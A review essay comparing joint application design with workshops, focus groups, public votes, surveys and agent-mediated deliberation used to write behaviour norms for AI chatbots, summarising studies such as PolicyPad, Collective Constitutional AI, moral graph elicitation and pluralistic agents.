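The closest counterparts to JAD are workshops in which a few people discuss how a chatbot should respond and turn their judgements into rules. Researchers usually run these workshops as experiments, and most sessions last one to three hours. They show that people with no training in AI can write quite specific rules in a short time. There is much less evidence that the rules are good, and the main published accounts do not cover the use of the rules in a model available to the public.

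### Nineteen workshops with OpenAI

The longest series of workshops ran from January to April 2024. OpenAI and a small group of outside researchers asked nine American mental-health experts how a model should respond to users who bring it their psychological problems. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes each. They totalled 19 to 28.5 hours, about as long as a three-day JAD session, but were spread over 15 weeks, and not everyone could attend every workshop.

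In the earlier weeks, the experts mostly sorted example user messages into categories and discussed when to split or combine the categories. Later they reviewed draft rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar ones and voted. A facilitator from OpenAI or the research team led each session. Feng and colleagues call the resulting set of rules a policy, meaning a behaviour specification for one field.

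The experts spent a lot of time on wording. One thought afterwards that the group had taken too long perfecting category names. Another said much the same about an exercise in writing ideal replies, because the point at that stage was to identify what was right or wrong with a reply. The facilitators agreed that language models could polish much of the wording later, as long as the experts had supplied enough of the substance.

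This would save time, but somebody else would again be translating what the users said, which JAD was supposed to prevent. Suppose a language model changes "tell them to call an ambulance" to "encourage them to seek urgent care". The new version sounds more professional, but a patient with chest pain might now drive to the hospital. A doctor would notice the difference, so the experts would still need to check the polished text.

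The discussions improved when the experts had a scenario to discuss. In one scenario, a user mentioned dark thoughts. One expert wanted the model to ask how serious the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and who could offer support. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, in case they could not reach a professional quickly. A third wanted to know whether the user could afford therapy, so the model could suggest a suitable service. A JAD facilitator gets similar detail from nurses by going through their work step by step.

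An earlier paper, *Case Repositories* (2023), describes six online workshops in which 20 legal experts, three or four at a time, compared types of reply to sample legal questions. They explained which considerations made a reply appropriate. In a case about data collection, for example, one consideration was the kind of user information at stake. The workshops produced a set of these considerations to guide the writing of further cases, whereas the mental-health experts went on to write rules.

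The mental-health experts had a more serious problem, which was that they couldn't see how their rules affected a model. For example, they wrote a rule against minimising a user's feelings. Clinicians sometimes find that minimising helps, but one expert doubted that a model could tell when it would. The group had no model that followed the rule, so they couldn't test whether it worked or made other replies worse. Another expert warned that a rule that looks good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

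Participants could have experimented with public chatbots during the workshops, but Feng and colleagues never saw them do so. The participants may have been too busy or not known how to give a chatbot their own rules.

JAD participants have this problem to a lesser degree. A nurse who looks at a drawing of the admissions screen can see that the policy number is in her way. Someone who reads a norm such as "Do not minimise the user's feelings" has no equivalent drawing, and has to guess how a model will apply it in thousands of different conversations.

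The experts all found working together in real time enjoyable and productive, and they settled most disagreements quickly. Feng and colleagues do not report what OpenAI did with the rules.

### A model that follows the draft

During parts of the last three workshops, the researchers showed the experts early versions of a tool called PolicyPad. The finished tool lets a small group write a specification together and try it out as they go.

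Suppose three doctors use it for the hospital's chat assistant. They start with a few scenarios and a short list of heuristics, which are standards for the draft's text, such as that each rule must be clear. They write in a shared document, and each doctor has a private sidebar with a model, Llama 3.3, that follows the current draft. One doctor adds the rule about chest pain and reruns the scenario about chest tightness after a heavy meal, to see whether the model now tells the user to call an ambulance. She can also continue the conversation as the user, insist that it is only heartburn, and see whether the model changes its advice.

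If a participant finds a bad reply, she can add the scenario to the shared document. The group can then rewrite the reply together, and a second model, o4-mini, suggests a rule that would lead to replies more like the new one. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), an earlier tool with a similar approach, users choose cases, mark whether a policy should allow or forbid each one, and draft the policy with a language model's help.

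Whenever the doctors save a version, PolicyPad reruns all the scenarios and flags heuristics that the draft may not meet. The doctors can also write a rule in a separate block that doesn't affect the model until they agree on it.

PolicyPad adds the draft to Llama's instructions without any training, so the doctors can see its effect at once. But another model, or one trained on the draft, might behave differently.

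### Did the tool lead to better rules?

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with ten mental-health experts, five of whom had attended the earlier workshops, and 12 law experts. The 22 experts worked in eight groups of two to four. Each group used both PolicyPad and a simpler tool, writing rules about the model's tone with one and guardrails (firm limits on its behaviour) with the other. The researchers varied the order of the tools and which task went with each. Each session took 90 minutes, including 25 minutes of writing with each tool.

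The simpler tool had the same shared editor and live model, but lacked the built-in scenarios, the heuristics and the feature that turns a rewritten reply into a rule. The groups could ask for a document containing the first message of each scenario. Both tools had a live model, so the experiment cannot show how much the experts in the OpenAI workshops lost by not having one.

The researchers judged 40 of the statements written with PolicyPad to be novel (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the simpler tool (18.2%). These figures imply totals of 77 and 55 statements, so the groups wrote more with PolicyPad and repeated existing rules less often.

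Many of the novel statements were about when a model should send the user to a professional. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer questions like "What can I do?" but refer "What should I do?" to a lawyer. Other statements set out procedures, such as a mental-health group's request that the model explain early on that the conversation was not confidential and then ask whether the user had any questions. Several groups wanted the model to collect basic facts before it helped, and one would "require the user to indicate their jurisdiction before providing full responses". This is sensible because the law differs from place to place, but it might annoy someone who only wants to know what a word in a contract means.

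To count as novel, a statement had to add something to OpenAI's Model Spec, the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts, taken together. The language model GPT-4.1 compared each statement with these texts three times, using a different definition of novelty each time. Only statements that it found novel all three times went on to two members of the research team, who judged them separately with relevant quotations from the existing texts beside them.

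The two annotators often disagreed at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). They mostly differed over what "novel" meant. They settled all but two cases by discussion, and those two counted as not novel.

These rules are strict, so the researchers may have undercounted novel statements for both tools. But the annotators were on the team that built PolicyPad, and Feng and colleagues do not mention hiding from them which tool each statement came from. Bias could have widened the gap, although a difference of 40 to 10 seems too large for bias alone to explain.

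The larger weakness is that novelty is measured against the Model Spec. The Spec has to cover every subject, so a rule drawn from ordinary clinical practice can be new to it even if every therapist takes the rule for granted. Such a rule can still be useful, because the developers may not know what therapists take for granted. But a bad rule can pass the novelty test just as easily.

PolicyPad appears to have helped experts write different rules, but the experts' own ratings, which are a better test of quality, show no advantage for it. Each group rated the work of another group in the same profession on a five-point scale. Texts written with either tool scored 4 for covering important considerations and 4 for agreement, with no significant difference. The study was small enough to miss a modest difference, and a score of 4 leaves little room for improvement.

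It is also unclear which part of PolicyPad made the difference. The groups that used it had complete scenarios to work from, and perhaps printed conversations would have worked nearly as well. They also had a 15-minute introduction in which they could try the features, compared with five minutes for the simpler tool. They accepted every rule that o4-mini suggested, and one participant said that even the imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas for others. Some of the 40 novel statements may therefore have come from a language model.

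The suggestions are not necessarily a bad idea, since a joint application design (JAD) facilitator also brings a draft for the group to criticise. But JAD participants usually do criticise it, and these experts had little time to do so. With PolicyPad, they produced a statement about every two and a half minutes.

The experts also rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness towards new colleagues. The separate groups still came to different conclusions. Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to suggest what a user should do next, while others saw no problem because a model is not bound by a lawyer's professional duties. Some mental-health experts accepted that a model could act like a therapist as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists. Each group wrote its own text, so unlike the nurses and clerks in the hospital, the experts did not have to reconcile these views.

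### Who does the writing

In the PolicyPad sessions, the experts decided what went into the text, but in other projects the researchers wrote the rules from what participants said. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is an early example from Google DeepMind. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four American communities: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each participant spent about half an hour rating sample conversations and then joined one 90-minute discussion.

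The participants explained what they found inappropriate in the chatbot's replies, and two researchers turned their comments into rules. For example, when someone complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. They combined similar rules from different groups and ended up with 38. Four outside experts then compared the rules with the participants' comments, whereas in a JAD session the participants would have checked the text themselves.

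The workshop rules differed from those that developers had written. Bergman and colleagues sorted several rulesets by theme and found that impartiality made up 21% of the workshop rules, 4% of the rules for a model called Sparrow, and none of the rules for Claude or Llama 2. The developers' rules focused more on preventing harm.

The sample conversations probably explain some of this difference. The researchers had chosen borderline examples of offensive or biased speech about the four communities, and people are likely to object to what they have just read. Human rights appeared in the Claude and Llama 2 rules but never came up in the focus groups, though this doesn't mean the participants thought them unimportant.

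Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully deliberative, because the groups did not have to reach a consensus. It was also not fully participatory, because participants did not propose rules or use the chatbot themselves. Later research would have to determine whether the rules would make a model less harmful.

A project at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gave participants a larger part in the writing. *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026) describes three three-hour workshops in which eight graduate students wrote rules for using AI in a design course. Two other students gave interviews. The rules apply to people and not to a model, but the procedure is close to joint application design. An important difference is that two students led the workshops and no teachers attended, so that participants could admit to breaking the existing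 rules. One participant said that ChatGPT had done 80 to 90% of some assignments.

Each student drafted rules on five topics, mostly from a list of 24 that the student leaders had prepared. The research team then reduced the 40 drafts to ten. The team checked with participants what they had meant, but also changed some of the substance. One student had proposed that people should use AI only in the later stages of a design, so that the ideas were their own. The researchers objected, citing earlier research, that AI can also help with early ideas. They may be right about the research, but a student could know this and still prefer to think without AI at the beginning.

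In the last workshop, the students tried out their rules on a design exercise and found that some worked badly. One rule limited AI to 50% of an assignment. A student who had planned a design and used AI only to lay it out faster found that this might break the rule, even though the decisions were the student's own. The group also dropped a requirement that everyone use the same AI tool, partly because it would have banned students from using tools they had built themselves, and decided instead that everyone should have access to the same tools. Unlike experts using PolicyPad, who can find such problems by watching a model follow their rules, the students found them by following the rules themselves.

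The students published the rules in a zine, a small self-made booklet, and some pages included notes from those who disagreed. On the 50% rule, one student wanted a limit of 30% and others thought the percentage irrelevant. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for a country's own AI model. The model's constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and would include the minority's wording for contested provisions. So far they have tested their process only in a computer simulation. Their proposal would keep disagreements on record, whereas each item on JAD's list of open issues has an owner who is supposed to resolve it.

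### Workshops that do not produce rules

People can also struggle to turn a bad experience with a model into a statement of what it should do. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academic researchers to keep a two-week diary of times when a language model's response did not suit what they were doing. Each researcher then attended one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours each.

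Like the hospital facilitator's count of records with 999 in the policy box, the diaries gave the groups specific incidents to discuss and not just general impressions. One participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American ones. Another had asked for help with a study involving people with mental-health problems, and the model criticised the plan for not including people in the middle of a crisis.

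The later steps were harder. The groups worked out which values were at stake, picked one kind of problem, and chose pictures as metaphors for how they wanted to deal with it. One participant compared working with a model to herding goats. The groups then designed controls for a chatbot, such as a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, or sliders for balancing one value against another. Arzberger and colleagues report that participants often struggled to connect these steps and that several designs remained abstract. The workshops did not lead to changes in any system.

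The metaphors were meant to free people from thinking only about existing chatbots, and they may have done so. But few people have any experience of deciding how sliders should represent their values, whereas a nurse already knows the answer when a JAD facilitator asks what information she needs next.

A longer workshop does not necessarily solve this. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day, in-person workshop, unusually long for this field and close to the length of a short JAD session. The 13 participants, aged 18 to 24, made storyboards and paper prototypes of chatbots for mental-health support. They had plenty of ideas, from which the researchers derived design principles. One was that a chatbot should ask about a user's background before giving advice. But the participants struggled to agree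 on what part a chatbot should play in mental-health care. A JAD sponsor would normally have settled such a basic question before the workshop.

### Six lunch breaks in a hospital

A project at Geneva University Hospitals comes closest to JAD in how each step uses the results of the previous one. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) studied what a hospital should tell people about its AI tools and what safeguards it should offer. They recruited 31 people, including health professionals, software developers, patients, relatives and medical students. Between 20 and 29 attended each of six workshops, which lasted about an hour to fit into a lunch break.

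1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI, without any introduction to the subject.
2. They sorted 26 possible forms of transparency by importance, and the organisers kept 18. The most popular was the right to ask for a human to review an automated decision, which 84% considered essential.
3. They considered five uses of AI, from a public chatbot to a tool that recommends treatment, and rated how much transparency each would need before they would accept it.
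4. They repeated the ratings after a technical briefing of up to 20 minutes.
5. Lawyers answered questions that had come up in the previous two workshops.
6. Small groups judged specific solutions that the organisers had prepared.

The briefing changed average ratings by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, much less than the differences between participants. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that people's demands depended more on what was at stake for the patient than on technical knowledge. This may be true, but participants had only 20 minutes to learn how a model works and what researchers can and cannot explain about it.

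In the second workshop, the organisers told participants to ignore feasibility. This kept the software developers from rejecting ideas too early, but it postponed the practical objections to the last workshop. A right to human contact, for instance, lost support for the most serious medical uses because participants doubted that the hospital could provide it. Of the 151 solutions, the groups accepted 79 as they were, rejected two, and wanted to discuss or rework the rest.

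The solutions are more about the information and safeguards around an AI tool than about how a model should answer a question. This makes them closer to ordinary software requirements than to the rules the therapists and lawyers wrote, and may have made them easier to agree on. A hospital can check whether it has published a notice about patients' data without interpreting a conversation.

### Time, output and effect

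| Workshops | Participants | Time for each participant | Output | Did a system change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI series (Feng and colleagues) | 9 mental-health experts | Up to 19–28.5 hours | Categories of user messages and draft rules | Not reported |
| PolicyPad test (Feng and colleagues) | 22 experts in mental health or law | 90 minutes | About 130 statements | Only the test model, through its instructions |
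| Focus groups (Bergman and colleagues) | 44 members of four communities | About 2 hours | 38 rules, written by researchers | No |
| Diary workshops (Arzberger and colleagues) | 12 academic researchers | About 3 hours, plus a diary | Values, metaphors and interface ideas | No |
| Geneva hospitals (Bjelogrlic and colleagues) | 20–29 staff, patients and others per session | Up to about 6 hours | 20 forms of transparency, 79 accepted solutions | Not yet |
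| Student workshops (Seki and colleagues) | 8 students, plus 2 interviewed | 11 paid hours | 10 rules for using AI in a course | The course rules changed, but no AI system |

Every project in the table except the OpenAI series took less than two full working days of each participant's time. These projects relied on conversation among a few people, whereas online processes can consult hundreds or thousands. Feng and colleagues found that groups of about three gave everyone room to contribute. A JAD group is usually several times larger, because it needs someone from each department that must accept the result.

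The student rules are the only ones in the table known to have taken effect outside an experiment. The course instructor, who was one of the researchers, adopted them the next time the course ran. Like a JAD sponsor, the instructor could do this without anyone else's agreement. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also work for the hospital that their results concern, and they plan to build the accepted solutions into AI tools it already uses next.

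## How are norms for AI collected from large numbers of ordinary people?

A company can't put a thousand people in one workshop. In the main methods for large samples, participants respond alone on a screen and never meet, so someone else has to combine their responses. This puts researchers back in the position of the analyst who interviewed Accounting and Sales separately, although language models now do much of the combining.

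The participants are also different. Most are lay people, and the organisers choose them to resemble a population rather than for their knowledge of a subject.

| Method | Sample | What each person does | Who turns it into text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023–24) | 1,002 US adults | Votes on about 35 statements and can add new ones | Participants write the statements, and researchers select, merge and reword them |
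| Moral graph elicitation (2024) | 500 US adults | Answers a chatbot's questions and judges three stories, in about 15 minutes | GPT-4, subject to the participant's edits |
| Collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranks four answers to each of 5 to 20 messages and explains why | OpenAI's researchers and a language model |
| Pluralistic agents (2026) | 746 US adults | Gives a short interview to an AI agent, which then joins a discussion | A language model |

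### Voting on other people's statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was much less strict than a JAD organiser's would be, but it still excluded people who had not heard of the technology and whom a chatbot might nevertheless affect.

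The participants used a website built on Polis, software in which people vote on one another's short statements. The instructions explained that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants could respond to each statement with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They could add a new statement only after voting on 30 others, which reduced duplicates and nonsensical entries.

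The organisers began with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without examples, people had been confused and had proposed statements outside the scope. Like the draft screen in a JAD session, the examples may have influenced what people thought to ask for. Huang and colleagues think the effect was small, because mainly the first few voters would have seen the examples.

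Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is 38 votes each, though the paper gives an average of 34. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, insults, and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where possible, they tried to rewrite statements rather than delete them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

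They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a new constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. The suggestion disappeared from Polis, whereas in a JAD session a programmer could have explained the problem to the person who made it, who might then have proposed that the chatbot tell users where to report a crime.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers divided participants into two opinion groups by their votes, then ranked each statement by a score that is high only if both groups tend to agree with it. A statement that the larger group loved and the smaller group rejected would have scored badly, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

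The researchers based the cutoff on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on the votes. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they also had 95. This made the two texts easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. But if Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public one would have included more statements on which people disagreed.

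Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Two or three people did each part of the manual work separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers could have distorted what the public wanted at every step. Participants do not vote on the finished text, whereas a JAD group reviews the scribe's record before leaving.

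### Does a public constitution produce a different model?

About half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour. Bergman and colleagues' focus groups also cared more about impartiality than developers did, so the emphasis on impartiality probably isn't peculiar to one sample.

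The researchers then trained one model on each text, using a method called constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares two possible answers to a message and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices become training data. Everything else about the two models was the same, including the other training data and the random numbers.

Training on the public constitution did not make the model less capable. It scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the model trained on Anthropic's text. It also showed less bias than that model on all nine dimensions of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it.

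On political questions, neither model leaned further than the other towards any part of the American spectrum. But the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining to give an opinion more often.

People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The difference on harm was barely significant, with scores of 0 for the public model and 22 for the other. The scale is labelled "harmfulness" in one place in the paper and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to say which model did better.

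The models also differed in ways that seemed to fit their texts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

This comparison is better evidence than most of the workshops provide, because a model was trained on the text and only the text differed. But it tests only the effect of the text. Two engineers could have written a constitution that stressed impartiality and accessibility without asking the public, and a model trained on it might have shown the same reduction in bias.

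The researchers also did not measure how closely either model followed its principles. A later paper, *C3AI* (2025), noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The hospital's chat assistant would face such a conflict if one principle favoured answering the user's question and another favoured calling an ambulance first.

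### An interview instead of a vote

A statement can win broad support by being vague. One principle in the public constitution was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that principles like this can mean many things and that nobody can tell which principle applies in a given conversation. Their alternative, which OpenAI supported, is moral graph elicitation.

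They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, where the person considers paying attention to them part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend might check whether it is open, which is only a practical condition, and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which reflects what the person values in friendship.

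The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete these steps:

1. **Choose a question.** The participant picks one of three messages that someone might send to a chatbot. They come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son will not do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.
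2. **Give an interview.** GPT-4 asks what a chatbot should consider when it answers. If the participant replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
3. **Approve a card.** GPT-4 writes a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit it until satisfied.
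4. **Look at other people's cards.** The participant marks which ones it would be wise to apply to the chosen question.
5. **Judge three stories.** In each one, written by GPT-4, someone moves from one value to another. The participant decides whether this person has become wiser.

If most participants who judge a pair of values agree that one is wiser in a certain context, the researchers draw an arrow between the two. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers rank the values using PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, so that support carries over from one value to the next. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, C also benefits from the votes for A.

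This ranking is meant partly to give people with relevant experience more influence without the organisers choosing them in advance. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, which appeared in just 22% of the 60 conversations.

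About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same proportion thought their value's final position in the graph was fair. The method scored higher on all the relevant questions than two Polis exercises the researchers ran with similar samples.

Klingefjord and colleagues believe many conflicts over values are illusory because people argue about slogans. They suggest that a rule such as following a religious leader may reflect a value such as helping someone find people with more life experience, and that people who would never accept the rule might accept this value.

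Turning ideological statements into values cards may hide disagreement as well as resolve it. If a participant begins with "Abortion is murder", a card about finding wise people to talk to leaves out their claim about abortion. Participants who opened with ideological statements were just as likely as others to feel that the values on their cards expressed what they cared about. But they had judged only the cards, and might have reacted differently to a chatbot that used them to advise the girl.

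A more serious problem is that GPT-4 proposed which value was an improvement and then wrote a story presenting the change as a gain in wisdom. Participants could reject the change, but agreeing with a well-told story is weaker evidence than choosing between two cards. The graph was very consistent, with only one small loop of circular judgements, but some of this consistency may come from GPT-4 rather than the participants. One way to check would be to write half of the stories in the opposite direction and see whether people still agreed.

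Participants were just as likely to select a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues interpret this as showing that the values apply to new situations. The same result would also occur if the cards were too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. The researchers had criticised the Polis principles for being too general.

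They showed how GPT-4 could look up relevant cards during a conversation and use them in its answer, but they had not yet trained a model on the graph.

### Ranking a chatbot's answers

In both of these methods, people have to describe good behaviour in the abstract or in an imagined case. OpenAI instead shows them some behaviour and asks what they think of it. This is probably easier for a lay participant, for the same reason that a nurse finds it easier to criticise a draft screen than to design one.

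OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 messages on subjects where the right answer might be a matter of opinion. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

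For each message, the participants ranked four answers and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. The participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

The participants did not read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

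The 80% figure measures the public's agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, so it doesn't show that the public agrees with 80% of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the text can support quite different rankings. The ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have predicted what people would like even where the Spec gave it little guidance, which would overstate the agreement. The figure also depends on which messages the survey included, and more questions about erotica would presumably have lowered it.

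OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a language model looked for patterns, suggested changes, and tested whether the ranking model agreed with people more often when it used the changed text. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a language model then checked whether people's explanations supported those changes.

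The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, for instance, they inferred that people would want a chatbot to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything in a sample of a million.

With either method, OpenAI sent the text to its internal reviewers without checking it with the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that the proposals may not match what they meant. Asking them would not have been especially difficult, since 685 of them later returned for another OpenAI study.

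### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others. A summary of its announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), gives an example of each.

The adopted change concerned political persuasion and looks more like a clarification than a concession. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience" and makes clear that the content can be about any politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulation.

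Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because someone might use this to target individuals on a large scale. This decision seems reasonable, but the survey could not have led to it. A participant who sees one tailored letter may find it harmless, and cannot judge what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter.

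A large share of survey participants supported a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, and OwnYourAI reports that it matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but the company deferred it, wanting more research on safeguards. Within two months, OpenAI had announced the feature anyway. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the chief executive then had to defend the decision against critics. After two delays, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to objections from people inside or close to the company. The survey seems to have had little influence on the outcome.

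### From rankings to reasons

A ranking shows which answer people prefer but not why. In January 2026, OpenAI published a dataset of the criteria from the same survey, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each message, participants rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After language models removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 messages.

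These criteria are much more specific than the principles from Polis. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted the chatbot to cite real pilot schemes, present both sides, and avoid hinting that poor people are lazy. The criteria can also conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the chatbot to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to include the Islamic context.

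Hitzig and colleagues kept all the criteria in one version of the dataset. For a shorter version, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and selected up to four that were popular and compatible with one another. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the views that dominated the sample. An unusual but sensible idea also had little chance of gathering support, because participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, whereas on Polis they could have voted for them.

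To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, including the 685 who returned, to rank new answers to 140 of the messages. Individuals preferred the answer that met more of the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria correctly predicted about 75% of the comparisons in the combined ranking of everyone who saw a message, so a set of criteria can describe a group's preferences fairly well but still be a poor guide to what an individual user wants.

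### Sending an agent to the discussion

Participants in these surveys never had to answer anyone who disagreed with them. Deliberative polls address this by bringing a sample of the public together to hear information and reasons, but they take up a lot of participants' time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could hold the discussion instead.

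Each person has an agent, a language model that interviews them and then argues on their behalf. The agents take turns, sending one message per round. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, hope this will let people contribute to far more discussions than they have time for. Agents could also discuss technical subjects that the people they represent have not studied, or confidential information that a company could not show those people.

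The first trial of the method used simulated people, whose agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents working together. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the resulting policies required human approval for some kinds of action. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in another group's policy 69% of the time, which suggests that much of the text would have been the same whoever took part.

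Anthis and colleagues therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, a task in which they could not all get what they wanted. For privacy, the priorities were requiring consent before companies use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for the use of their data.

This makes disagreement easy to measure, but it also makes the experiment less relevant to specifying behaviour. A decision to spend 40% of a budget on consent does not specify how a chatbot should respond when a user asks it to find a neighbour's phone number. The study is better evidence of how people feel about having an agent than of whether agents can write good norms.

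### What 746 people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues registered their hypotheses before running the study with real people. After excluding 68 who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants, recruited to resemble the US population. Everyone tried three processes in a random order:

- **Direct discussion:** The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people.
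- **Pluralistic agents:** The participant gave an interview, and an agent took their place in the discussion.
- **Single AI:** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, also using four mock interviews.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Satisfaction on a ten-point scale averaged 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated direct discussion and the agents about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

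The paper's abstract gives a more favourable figure, with agents closing 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire people completed after each process. When people compared the three processes directly on the ten-point scale, the agents closed a little over half of the gap.

"Direct discussion" also meant talking to machines. Some participants found it hard to keep up with them, which may have made having an agent more attractive. When the researchers asked people to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split, but none of them had taken part in such a discussion in the study. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would rather send an agent than attend a workshop.

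Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," and another felt a lack of control after such a short interview. People who joined the discussion themselves changed their own budgets more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9. The difference is small, but it suggests a drawback of delegation. In a JAD session, the billing clerk may change her mind when she hears why a nurse cannot wait for a policy number, but she may not if an agent hears it for her.

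### How instructions change an agent's influence

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, varying each agent's instructions. They measured a person's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the person wanted. To calculate similarity, they added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

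People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state their preferences in numbers. Telling an agent to be more logical or more emotional made no significant difference. Agents also did better if they spoke later in a round or were based on Claude Opus 5, and worse if they were based on Mistral Large.

A second experiment, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how much this matters. The final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group. Each step down on a ten-step scale of cooperativeness added 0.34 points, so going from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about three points, roughly half the gain from having an agent at all. Lengthening the agent's messages from 5 words to 100 would add slightly more than that. Exaggerating worked no better than stating the numbers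 honestly.

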